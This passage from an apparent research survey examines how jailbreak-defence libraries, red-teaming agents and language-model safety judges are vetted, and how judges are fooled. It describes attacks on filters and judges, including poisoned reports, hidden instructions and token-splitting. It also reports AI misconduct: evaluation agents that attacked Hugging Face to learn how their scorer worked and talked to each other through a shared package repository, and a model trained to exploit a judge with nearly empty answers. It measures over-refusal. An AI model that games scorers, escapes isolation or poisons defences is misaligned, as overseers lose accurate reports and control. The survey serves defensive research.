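These are large reductions, and on Gemini the success rate was already close to zero after the first batch of 20 attacks. The smallest figures are a little hard to explain. The system needs at least one successful attack before it can write a rule, and if Hu and Hooi used all 520 AdvBench requests, 0.1% is about half a request. They may have averaged several runs, or the system's own judge may have counted a success that GPT-4o-mini didn't.

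The same paper tested In-Context Defense, which uses fixed demonstrations, on Qwen. It lowered the success rate of the coding disguise from 57% to 23% but raised ReNeLLM's from 27% to 43%. It did as well as the rule memory, or slightly better, against the other two disguises, but the rule memory did well against all four.

It's less clear that the stored rules explain the low success rates. Hu and Hooi also tested AegisLLM, a defence that uses several models but stores nothing between requests. Attacks against it on Qwen succeeded 1%, 4%, 2% and 1% of the time, in the order of the table, which is about the same as with the rule memory. AegisLLM did much worse on a cruder measure that counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. But that measure favours the rule memory, which instructs the model to begin an outright refusal with a standard phrase.

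The test also made the task easier than it would be in use. Hu and Hooi sent harmful requests in separate streams, one for each type of disguise, so a rule that refused everything in a given format would get a perfect score on that stream. A test of whether the rules are too broad would also need harmless requests in the same format, such as ordinary coding tasks for the coding disguise.

### When the judge's errors become rules

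Hu and Hooi write in their abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows, but in their appendix, Qwen's refusal rate on the harmless XSTest prompts rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% with the rules from all four attacks. XSTest has 250 such prompts, so refusals rose from 9 to 24.

They attribute the rise to the classifier mistaking phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks, not to the growth of the memory. This is only partly convincing, because an extra refusal needs both a misclassified request and a stored rule to retrieve. With an empty memory, the classifier could make the same mistakes without causing extra refusals, so a developer who tested the system only on its first day would miss them.

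In their limitations section, Hu and Hooi acknowledge that the judge and classifier inherit the errors of the model they run on. Both use the same model as the rest of the defence, so in the Qwen experiments a small model was apparently scoring its own answers. If the model scores too strictly, the system may write a rule against a harmless format and apply it to everyone who uses that format. If it scores too leniently, the system writes no rule and the attack keeps working.

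The classifier can also stop the system from learning. If it labels a request benign, the system won't write a rule, even when the judge scores the answer 10 out of 10. This protects ordinary users from some mistaken rules. But the classifier will also label a jailbreak benign if it looks entirely ordinary, so the system may never learn from it. A vetter could instead send these disagreements to a person. There would probably be few, and each would be either a false alarm by the judge or an attack the classifier failed to detect.

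### One jailbreak, a thousand examples

Rapid Response is older than the other two defences and the only one that a major developer is known to have adopted. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no defence will stop every jailbreak, so a developer should learn to block new ones quickly. One example is usually not enough to train a filter, so they used a language model to write more, which they called jailbreak proliferation.

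The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B an observed jailbreak and a different harmful goal. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that applied it to the new goal. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of six types of attack, producing about 6,000 examples. They added an equal number of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and trained Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's classifier, to tell the two groups apart.

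Given one observed example of each type of attack, the trained filter lowered the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% on unseen variants. These are relative reductions, so if 50% of attacks had succeeded before, 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed afterwards.

Much of the filter's effectiveness came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues trained it only on the observed jailbreaks, repeated to keep the dataset the same size, the average attack success rate was 12%. With 1,000 generated examples per attack type, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to generate the examples also helped, but less, and not consistently.

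They also tried a version that more closely resembles a demonstration library. For each new request, the software retrieved the five most similar jailbreaks, observed or generated, and inserted them into the filter's input. This version needs no training and held up better against unseen variants than two simpler methods, but the trained filter worked best overall. A developer who chose a library over training would therefore lose some protection but could add and remove entries more easily.

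All five versions that Peng and colleagues tested refused more of the harmless WildChat requests than before. They consider the increase acceptable. It was smallest for the trained filter, whose threshold they had set to keep refusals on the training data at the original level. But the harmless requests in that training data also came from WildChat, and they note that the filter may have partly adapted to that dataset. WildChat is also an easy test, because its creators had removed inappropriate content, which probably also removed many requests that sound dangerous but aren't.

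### Where developers use Rapid Response

Anthropic adopted rapid response for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company ranks newly discovered jailbreaks by severity, generates similar ones with a language model and trains a classifier to block them. The classifiers were initially meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. A later Anthropic risk report again lists rapid response among the safeguards for models at this level.

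Anthropic also tested the method on its own data, using about 16,000 prompts from people hired or invited to break an earlier system (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). Researchers split the prompts by date, generated new examples from the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test than Peng and colleagues' benchmark, because the later attacks came from people who were still trying new things.

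The drawback was a rise in false positives, from 17.9% to 21.5%, on the biology questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic suggests that the classifier had started to block more general biology, and that adding harmless examples of advanced biology could correct this. An average over ordinary conversations would hardly have shown the increase, since few people ask graduate-level biology questions.

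Anthropic's process also differs from the research version in how it finds jailbreaks. The company pays outside testers to report them, has contractors watch public forums and black markets, and runs slower classifiers over past conversations. It can therefore know something about where a jailbreak came from, but the examples generated from a report can be flawed even when the source is trusted.

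### Checking the generated examples

Checking the original report isn't enough, because the filter trains mostly on what the generating model writes. Peng and colleagues found many cases where the model failed to follow its instructions. In one, they asked for a jailbreak that seeks bomb-making instructions, and the model wrote a request for a household device that could warn a community of an emergency. The prompt kept the original attack's manipulative framing, but the request was harmless. The whole prompt would be labelled as an attack in the training set.

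The filter worked well despite these mistakes, so it can evidently tolerate some scattered, accidental ones. Mistakes that push in the same direction are more dangerous. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a small share of hostile submissions caused the retrained classifier to make severe errors, both blocking harmless requests and letting jailbreaks through.

Before generating examples, a developer should therefore check that the reported jailbreak is real and worth defending against. After generation, the developer should check that each example is still a request for something harmful and still uses the reported method. An example that fails either test may train the filter to block something ordinary people write.

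Reading all 1,000 examples for one attack would take a person about a working day. If the developer can read only a sample, it should record which report each example came from and read some from every report. Suppose 300 reports produce 20 examples each, and every example from one report is bad. A random sample of 300 of the 6,000 examples has about a 64% chance of including at least one bad example. Reading one example from each report also means reading 300 examples, but it is certain to include a bad one.

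Some harmful patterns are visible only across many examples, like the refusals that Kim and Kim tied to the word "shoot". The developer should therefore also test the retrained filter on harmless requests before releasing it, and report the results separately for different subjects and formats. Anthropic estimates that creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, so a thorough evaluation needn't make the response slow. The company warns that deployment can take days, which leaves time for people to look at a suspicious result.

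### What a filter can't see in training data

Even a careful reader may miss a problem when a developer trains a model on another model's text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output in the wrong format, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

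They repeated the experiment with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the copy still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. Language-model classifiers couldn't reliably detect the traits in the data.

This seems to happen because the models start from the same weights. When one of them changes slightly, its outputs carry traces of the change. Training the other model to imitate those outputs pushes its weights in a similar direction, even if the outputs are about something else. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. In their experiments, the traits generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights.

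This would matter most to a developer who has a model write refusals and then trains another copy of the same model on them. If the first copy had acquired a bad trait, the second could pick it up from the refusals even if every refusal was sound. The risk in Peng and colleagues' experiment was probably small, because the generating model and the filter were different models. The risk also seems small when a defence only inserts examples from its library into the input, because Cloud and colleagues found that showing a model the data without training on it did not pass on the trait.

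Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, were usually enough to suppress it. A developer could also have an unrelated model write the refusals. A vetter still can't judge this risk from a candidate's text, and would need a record of which model wrote it.

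### Who supplies, who judges and what can be undone

The table compares the three systems as their designers describe them. For Rapid Response, it covers the research version with a trained filter.

| | GuardrailAgent | Rule memory | Rapid Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies candidates | Authors of public datasets and papers, and users whose attacks the input agent misses | Users whose attacks succeed | Attackers whose jailbreaks the developer observes, with a model writing the variants |
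| Who or what judges them | Popularity for datasets, the output agent for missed attacks | A judge's score, combined with a classifier's label | A judge for the observed jailbreak, no described check for the variants |
| Can the developer withdraw an entry? | Yes, by deleting it | Yes, by deleting the rule | Only by retraining without it |

In all three defences, potential attackers supply some of the material that goes into the library. The hypothetical spreadsheet attack on SCR works only if the developer accepts a false report. With the rule memory, an attacker might only need to get one harmful answer inside a spreadsheet task, because the system could then write a rule against the spreadsheet format by itself. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is plausible because the system is instructed to describe an attack's method and ignore its topic, so the rule could describe the spreadsheet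 and leave out the harmful request.

Deleting an entry is easy only if someone can find it. Chang and colleagues write that GuardrailAgent can store summaries or vectors of users' requests, rather than the original text, to protect privacy. A person can't read a vector, so a reviewer who wanted to know why the system blocks travel itineraries might have to search by trial and error. Hu and Hooi's rules are in plain English, which makes a bad one easier to spot. But a rule contains only a label, a description and an instruction, so it doesn't show which conversation led to it.

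Rapid Response has the opposite problem. The training examples are readable, but once the filter has been trained on them, deleting them doesn't change it. The developer has to remove every example that came from the bad report and retrain the filter. With Anthropic's timings, this would take two or three hours plus any delay in deployment, so it is quite practical if the developer has recorded which report each example came from. Otherwise, they would have to search thousands of examples for the bad ones or throw out the whole batch.

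The three systems also differ in how much human work automation saves. A person would need about 50 hours to read 6,000 generated examples at half a minute each. The much smaller rule memory would hold at most sixteen rules if each of the four disguises had one label, and a person could read them in under ten minutes.

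## What red-teaming agents can test about a candidate

None of those three defences tests an entry before storing it. A red-teaming agent could do so by adding the candidate to a copy of the library, sending requests to the protected model and seeing what changes. Published red-teaming agents look for failures in models and other agents instead, but their methods would mostly carry over.

### How the agents work

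A red-teaming agent plans a test, runs it and reads what the target did. A judge then scores the result, and the agent uses the score to plan the next test.

*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) applied this loop to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that reads its settings from text files and gains abilities from skills, which are downloadable instruction files. For each skill, a model listed several harmful actions, such as deleting messages that the user wanted to keep. An orchestrating model then searched for harmless-looking settings under which the assistant would take one of those actions. In each round it picked an earlier attempt and proposed five variations, each changing one file. It favoured near misses, but about a fifth of the time it picked any earlier attempt at random, which kept it from getting stuck on one idea. The assistant ran with simulated tools, so it couldn't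 do any real damage.

The judge in CONTRA originally decided only whether the action had happened, so it counted a failure even when the user had explicitly authorised the action. Nöther and colleagues therefore also had the judge rate the safety of the whole run from 1 to 5, and counted a failure only if the rating was 3 or below. A vetter needs a similar rule, because a model that safely answers part of a risky request hasn't failed.

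Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, put more effort into planning. Their system lists specific harms that an agent could cause with its tools, then writes several test cases for each harm. It is given the earlier cases so that it can make each new one different. Compared with writing all the cases in one step, this raised the number of distinct sequences of tool use from 15.6 to 28.4 per agent and type of risk. When the target refuses a test, another model rewrites the test up to three times. When the rewriter was given a record of what the target had done, it turned 46% of GPT-5-mini's refusals into failures, compared with 34% for three independent rewrites. The target models ran at their lowest reasoning effort to save money, so these rates may be higher than in normal use.

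*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a memory of which methods had worked before and a relevance check that replaces tests that have drifted away from the risk in question. One agent also reads research papers and writes code for new attacks. An attack that succeeds on less than 30% of a small set of test requests goes back for revision before it can join the attack library. This is the closest of the three to vetting by trial, but a safety demonstration, unlike an attack, must also avoid doing harm elsewhere.

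| | CONTRA | SIRAJ | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 473 skills, 1,590 harmful actions | 16 agents, 123 tools, 1,920 test cases | 314 categories of risk |
| Effort | Up to 125 settings per search | About 7,000 tokens read and 3,400 written per test case, with GPT-5 as target | 14 model calls per test case on Llama-3.1-70B, after 82 calls to build the attack library |
| Comparison with people | Judge 98.5% accurate on 200 runs | Judge agreed with people on 94 of 100 runs | Test prompts about as varied as a human-written set |

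Each test takes little compute. AutoRedTeamer used 14 calls and succeeded 82% of the time, while TAP, the branching search that Chen and colleagues used against SCR, took 762 calls and succeeded 60% of the time. SIRAJ's figures are for an 8-billion-parameter rewriting model that did about as well as its 671-billion-parameter teacher while writing less than a third as much text. But SIRAJ's attack results come from only 384 of its 1,920 test cases, and AutoRedTeamer's targets date from 2024.

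The judges appear accurate, but even a small error rate can produce false reports over a long search. If a judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of sound runs, an agent that tries 125 variations has about a 72% chance of getting at least one false report. CONTRA's false reports were evidently rarer than this, since the human check included 100 reported failures and found at most three errors. Still, a vetter should repeat a failed test before it rejects a candidate.

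### Five checks on a candidate

The procedure proposed below combines these designs with the known ways a demonstration can go wrong. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. The response is safe. The agent reads all of it beside the exact request that the library will store with it, and looks for partial help as well as plain compliance.
2. The example lowers the success of held-out attacks of its type. The agent applies the same method of attack to harmful requests that appear nowhere in the library, and counts how many succeed.
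3. The example doesn't raise over-refusal. The agent sends harmless requests that share the candidate's format or its striking words, along with some ordinary ones.
4. The example doesn't weaken other protections. The agent sends other kinds of attack, and harmful requests with no disguise.
5. The software retrieves the example where the developer intended, and not elsewhere.

For the second, third and fourth checks, the agent runs the same test on two copies of the library, one with the candidate and one without. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo et al., 2026) used a similar comparison to check its tests of whether web-searching agents repeat bad information. It kept a test only if a baseline agent gave the harmful answer when a bad web page was among its search results and didn't give it when the page was absent. The equivalent rule for a library is that the attack must succeed fairly often without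 the candidate. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, even an excellent candidate can't show much improvement.

The fourth check matters even for a candidate with a perfect response. SCR retrieves four entries for each query, so a new entry that is retrieved pushes out an old one. If the old one was more useful for that query, the library has become worse.

The retrieval check is worth running early because it doesn't require any answers from the protected model. It also shows where to aim the other tests, because in a library like SCR, a candidate can't affect the answer to a query that doesn't retrieve it. With a trained filter, by contrast, any training example might affect any request, and the developer has to retrain the filter to see the effect.

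Testing examples one at a time can also mislead. If an agent removed one of the 100 examples that SCR adds for a new attack, the software would retrieve four of the other 99, so each example would look useless even though the batch is very useful. The agent should test the benefits of the whole batch, but still read every response and send some requests close to each example, in case a good batch contains a bad one.

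### The same example on another model

An agent that runs these checks on one model learns about that model. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (from the bank Capital One) shows how much the result can change. The experiments mixed harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which the assistant answers an ordinary question. They then tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random draws of demonstrations. The analysis fitted the formula

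ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(H + 1) + β₂ ln(B + 1),

where P is the chance that the model answers a harmful request, H the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is negative, harmless demonstrations make the model safer.

The coefficient β₂ was −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B, −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and +0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B. For OLMo-3.1-32B it was too close to zero to tell whether it was positive or negative. Increasing the number of harmless demonstrations, B, from 0 to 31 multiplies B + 1 by 32, so the odds of a harmful answer change by a factor of 32 to the power β₂. They fall by half on Gemma and by 46% on Llama, but rise by 12% on GPT-OSS. The rise is small, and GPT-OSS resisted the harmful demonstrations well anyway. But an agent that had tested only Gemma would have concluded that harmless demonstrations protect against harmful ones, which isn't true of all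 four models.

Even two versions of one model can respond differently to the same demonstrations. OLMo's developers publish copies from several stages of its training. In the copy trained only to imitate good answers, 31 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of a harmful answer by about 38%. In the next copy, also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, the effect disappeared. A developer who updates the protected model should therefore repeat the checks.

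With 32 demonstrations of each kind, models gave more harmful answers when the harmful demonstrations came last, just before the request, than when they came first. The gap was 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo, but GPT-OSS hardly changed. The way software orders retrieved examples can therefore affect safety, and a candidate that causes no harm when placed first may cause some when placed last.

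These experiments didn't include refusals, so they don't directly measure what a safety demonstration does. They are most relevant to a library that stores helpful answers to harmless requests alongside its refusals. They also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even if it was useless.

An agent needs to look past the first few words of a response to score it correctly. When the demonstrations all began with a cheerful offer to help, Llama copied the opening in 52% of its refusals, and Gemma in 0.1%. A scorer that looked only at the opening would count about half of Llama's refusals as failures. The demonstrations would then seem to have worked on Gemma and failed on Llama, when only the style of refusal differed.

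The other examples in the input matter too. In CONTRA, changing a single file produced the harmful action in 8.3% of cases, while changing up to five produced it in 39.2%, so most of the failures came from combinations. A candidate may similarly be safe by itself but lead to harmful actions when it appears with certain other examples. If the input holds four examples and nine other entries are close enough to appear with the candidate, there are 84 ways to choose the other three and 24 ways to order all four, which makes 2,016 possible inputs. The agent can't test them all against every request, but it can record which combinations the software retrieves for realistic queries and test those.

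The system around the model also changes the result. Dong and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini in three kinds of search agent. Bad web pages misled it 90.5% of the time when it received one set of search results, 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% in a longer research procedure. A pass therefore applies only to the model, prompt format and retrieval setting tested, and the red-teaming agent should record all three with its verdict.

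### How many prompts each check needs

Suppose an agent runs the second check with 100 attack prompts in each arm (with and without the candidate), and the attack success rate falls from 50% to 20%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.064,

so the 95% interval is 30 points, give or take about 13. Even a fall of 17 points would be well worth having, so 100 prompts are enough to show a clear benefit.

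Over-refusal is harder to measure because it's rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the agent needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

prompts in each arm. An agent that ran all 250 harmless XSTest prompts in both arms would detect this rise only about a quarter of the time.

Using the same prompts in both arms helps because the agent can count the prompts whose answers changed. If 2.5% of prompts go from an answer to a refusal and 0.5% go the other way, about 590 prompts are enough. Running each prompt several times, as Dong and colleagues did, evens out some of the randomness in a model's answers. But three answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the agent learns less from 100 prompts run three times than from 300 different prompts.

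The retrieval check can save many more prompts. If a tenth of harmless prompts retrieve the candidate, and refusals on those prompts rise from 2% to 22%, the refusal rate over all prompts again rises from 2% to 4%. The agent needs 1,140 prompts per arm to detect that rise, but only about 40 per arm if it tests only prompts that retrieve the candidate.

An agent shouldn't pass a candidate just because it found no significant rise in refusals. With ten prompts it would almost never find one. The agent should instead require results that exclude a rise above some limit, which is harder to do with fewer prompts. If the true refusal rate is 2% in both arms, excluding a two-point rise takes about 770 prompts per arm, again with an 80% chance of success.

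The second check has the opposite problem of letting useless candidates pass by luck. If the agent accepts any improvement that would occur by chance at most one time in twenty, about 50 of every 1,000 such candidates will get through. Retesting the apparent successes on new prompts would reduce the 50 to two or three.

### When the agent finds no failure

If an agent tries 100 randomly chosen prompts and none causes a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. (For n prompts, the limit is roughly 3/n.) This limit applies only to prompts like the ones sampled, and an attacker can search for the one wording that works instead of sampling at random.

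A directed search doesn't give a firm limit either. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues found that their success rate against GPT-5 kept rising when they allowed more than three rounds of rewriting, so GPT-5 would later fail many of the tests it had passed after three rounds. Reports of a clean result should always state how many attempts were made.

CONTRA shows how easily people can overread a clean result. No harmful action succeeded on one calendar skill, and a case report written by a language model describes it as the most resistant skill in the study. But the search had tried only two harmful actions on it. If every action had the overall 39% chance of success, both would fail about 37% of the time. By the same reasoning, about a fifth of all the skills would have looked clean by luck, and about a quarter actually looked clean.

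Dong and colleagues warn that a test may find no unsafe answers only because it couldn't have produced any, which creates "a false sense of safety". For example, an agent might write an attack so clumsy that any model would refuse it, and then credit the candidate with the refusal. Zhou, Wu and colleagues describe a related risk, that their agent may learn the weaknesses of one model or test setup and miss those that matter elsewhere.

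A developer can measure how often an agent misses faults by adding examples with known faults to the queue. If the developer adds 50 and the agent catches them all, its catch rate for faults of that kind is probably above 94%. This result is weak evidence about kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant, so the developer should add new kinds as they are discovered.

### What the agent is rewarded for

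A reward may be a number used in training, an instruction in a prompt, or the figure a developer uses to choose between two agents. Any of these can push the agent towards the wrong kind of work.

An agent rewarded for each candidate admitted does best by running few tests, choosing weak attacks and stopping before anything goes wrong. An agent rewarded for each failure it finds may instead write bizarre requests that no user would send, report trivial faults as serious ones, or test something other than the candidate. SIRAJ also rewards faithfulness to the original test, to try to prevent this kind of drift. But a successful attack earns 1 point and perfect faithfulness only 0.4, so a successful attack that abandons the original test can earn more than a faithful one that fails.

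Rewarding correct decisions fails when most candidates are sound. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with 20 harmful ones, the vetter made 949 correct decisions, but an agent that admitted everything would make 980. The careful vetter is better only if a false admission is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false rejection, so the developer has to decide how bad each error is relative to the other before choosing an agent.

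Taking some decisions away from the agent would also help. The developer can fix the number of prompts in advance, keep a hidden set of test requests, and have separate software apply the admission rule. The agent would still look for failures, but it couldn't choose a test too small to find any.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviews an incident at OpenAI in which agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face. According to the review, they seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared package repository. This shows why a developer should limit a testing agent's access to what its task requires.

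To vet a candidate, an agent needs to read it, query the protected model and change a temporary copy of the library. It doesn't need to write to the live library, see the scorer's code or contact agents vetting other candidates.

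## Errors and manipulation of language-model judges

Even a testing agent with limited access needs a judge to score the responses it collects, and most automatic vetters also use a judge to read the candidate demonstration. Judges make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them, and they can make more when an attacker has written part of the text. Vetting errors can last longer than errors in filtering single requests, because a bad demonstration stays in the library and may be shown to the model for months.

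### How judges compare with people on unusual responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on responses to jailbreak attempts. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both plainly and under four types of attack. They collected labels for 6,642 responses.

People scored each response from 1 (a refusal with reasons) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted scores of 3 (partial help with caveats) or higher as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. They labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and workers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the rest. The researchers checked 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

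The four judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, all built by other groups for safety work. The researchers tested them on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the main text and 53% according to a caption.

The judges' accuracy depended on what the researchers call attack, model and data shifts. In an attack shift, a jailbreak produces odd or garbled responses unlike those the judge learned from. In a model shift, the responses come from a model with a different style. In a data shift, the topic changes, and subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than open violence. The shifts also interact. When the models received plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 58% of those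 from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict wouldn't solve the problem, because JailJudge gives Llama's harmful and harmless responses similar scores. The researchers calculated the chance that it scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. On Llama's responses, this ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, and guessing would give 0.5.

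However, judges are probably better in general than the paper's title suggests. People labelled only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This screening removed most plain refusals, which any judge should get right. People found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also describes harmless scores as more common.) The experiment therefore measures how well a second judge can tell which of the responses flagged by a first judge are actually harmful.

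The screening also left unlabelled any harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't show how often the other judges would have missed it too. These shared misses matter most for a library because they let harmful candidates in.

### Why good results on familiar cases can mislead

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of responses. If most of those responses are plain refusals or plain compliance, the judge can score well even if it misjudges many of the others. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of plain responses but only 55% of unusual ones. Its accuracy will be about 94% on a test set where 10% of the responses are unusual, but only about 72% on candidates for a library if 60% of them are unusual.

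A library is likely to receive many unusual candidates because it exists to respond to new attacks. The first example of a new attack is much more useful to it than another example of a familiar one, but the judge's test results are most informative about familiar attacks. If a developer has the judge report its confidence and sends only the doubtful cases to a person, many cases that the person should see may be missed. Earlier work reviewed in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence becomes less reliable under jailbreak attack.

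Judge errors also distort the tests that a red-teaming agent runs. Let s be the true attack success rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The agent then observes a success rate of

ts + f(1 − s).

In the earlier example, a good candidate lowered the success rate from 50% to 20%. With t at 90% and f at 30%, the agent would measure a fall from 60% to 42%. The apparent benefit would be 18 points instead of 30, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 14 points if each arm had 100 prompts.

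This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both arms, but a new example might change the style of the model's refusals. If the refusals became longer and the judge wrongly flagged 45% of them instead of 30%, the observed rate would fall only from 60% to 54%, and the agent would probably reject a very useful candidate.

### Repairs for ordinary error

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes three remedies, which were designed for benchmarks and only partly suit a library. One is to collect several flagged responses before concluding that an attack works. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is about 92%. A red-teaming agent could use this rule to test whether an attack still succeeds, but the rule doesn't help a vetter decide whether a particular response is safe to store.

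Another remedy is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, ranked strongest before this correction and weakest after it, because its many attempts had often produced a response that the judge wrongly called harmful. A developer who drafts many refusals and stores the one that the judge rates safest runs a similar risk, since the top score may reflect an error by the judge. The correction can estimate how many bad entries a library holds, but it can't identify them.

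The researchers also suggest testing only on requests that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%. They seem to have chosen the 41 and measured the improvement on the same labels, so part of the gain is probably luck. A library still has to cover difficult subjects, because attackers will use them, but people could review the candidates on those subjects.

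### Instructions hidden in a candidate

Since even a sound candidate normally contains a jailbreak, a vetter may have trouble noticing a further instruction aimed at the vetter itself.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges against 15 types of attack in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. The judges graded the quality, not the safety, of translations, summaries, code and answers to questions. For each task, a model wrote a deliberately poor answer, people checked that it was poor, and the attack then altered it to get a better verdict.

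On translation, the most effective attack combined several kinds of hidden instruction. When four judges had to choose between the altered answer and a good one, they chose the altered answer 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When they graded the altered answer by itself, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases.

The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks. Li and colleagues put the judge's score and a separate measure of quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate

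(change in judge's score) − (change in measured quality).

Any result above zero counts as a successful attack, including when the added text slightly lowers the measured quality and the judge leaves its score unchanged. The judge's choice between two answers better indicates whether manipulation would change a decision.

The size of the score change also matters. Across seven attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 was 83%, but the average shift was only 0.12, or a little over one point out of ten. A shift that small would matter mainly for candidates close to the admission threshold. Against the open model gpt-oss-120B, the success rate was 92% and the average shift was 0.26. One type of hidden instruction shifted that model's scores by 0.86, enough to turn a grade near the bottom of the scale into one near the top.

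*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of judges and security. It reports that Maloyan and Namiot (2025) fooled open models in 50% to 68% of attempts on average, compared with 27% to 44% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Attackers who could reach the judge's own instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often than those who could only write the text under review.

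Keeping the judge's model private may not do much to prevent manipulation. Shi and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to find injected text that worked on open models, with average success rates of 89% to 99%. Text developed on a small Llama model also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time and on GPT-4 79% of the time.

The newest general-purpose model among these judges seems to be GPT-5, from 2025, so the rates may not apply to the models a developer would choose today. But Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models or more capable ones, so newer models may still have the same problem.

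### Attacks on the judge's standards

An attacker who can alter a judge's written criteria may not need to put anything unusual in a candidate. Ding and colleagues (2026), whom Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, made small changes to a judge's criteria. The judge still did well on the usual validation tests, but its accuracy fell by up to 27.9% on harmlessness tasks outside those tests. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria as better written than the originals, so a quick human review might well approve them. The bias also passed into models trained on the judge's verdicts.

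An attacker can also manipulate a judge through its training data. In experiments by Tong and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave the attacker's model. This would be especially dangerous if a developer retrained the judge on the library's past decisions, because a few false admissions could teach it to admit more entries like them. The developer should keep a separate training set that contributors can't add to, and record every change to the criteria.

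### Tone and formatting

A judge can also respond to features that contain no instruction. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. This is a problem for a safety-demonstration library, where many sound responses begin with an apology. A response that apologises and then supplies half of the forbidden answer looks like a typical refusal and contains the apology that judges favour.

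Small changes to a response can also hide harmful content from a judge. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues describes an attack that inserts symbols into a response to change how the judge divides words into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The attack reduced detection of unsafe content by 12% on average across ten judges. But for one jailbreak, the share of unsafe responses detected by ShieldLM, a safety judge, fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

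Software could remove such symbols before the judge reads a candidate, but it should store the cleaned version, because otherwise the protected model would receive text that the judge had not checked. If the candidate contains a disguised request, cleaning might also remove the disguise that the example was meant to cover, so the vetter may need to read both versions.

In other experiments in the survey, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave judges nearly empty answers to questions with a known solution. Judges accepted some of these answers as correct up to 80% of the time. Larger models were often worse, apparently because they solved the question themselves instead of checking the answer they were given. A safety judge might make a related mistake if it thinks of a good refusal and gives the candidate credit for it.

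Zhao and colleagues also saw a model learn to exploit the weakness without an attacker's help. They rewarded the model during training whenever the judge accepted its answer, and it eventually produced little except the nearly empty answers. An agent that drafts safety demonstrations and receives a reward from the vetter could likewise learn to exploit the vetter's weaknesses.

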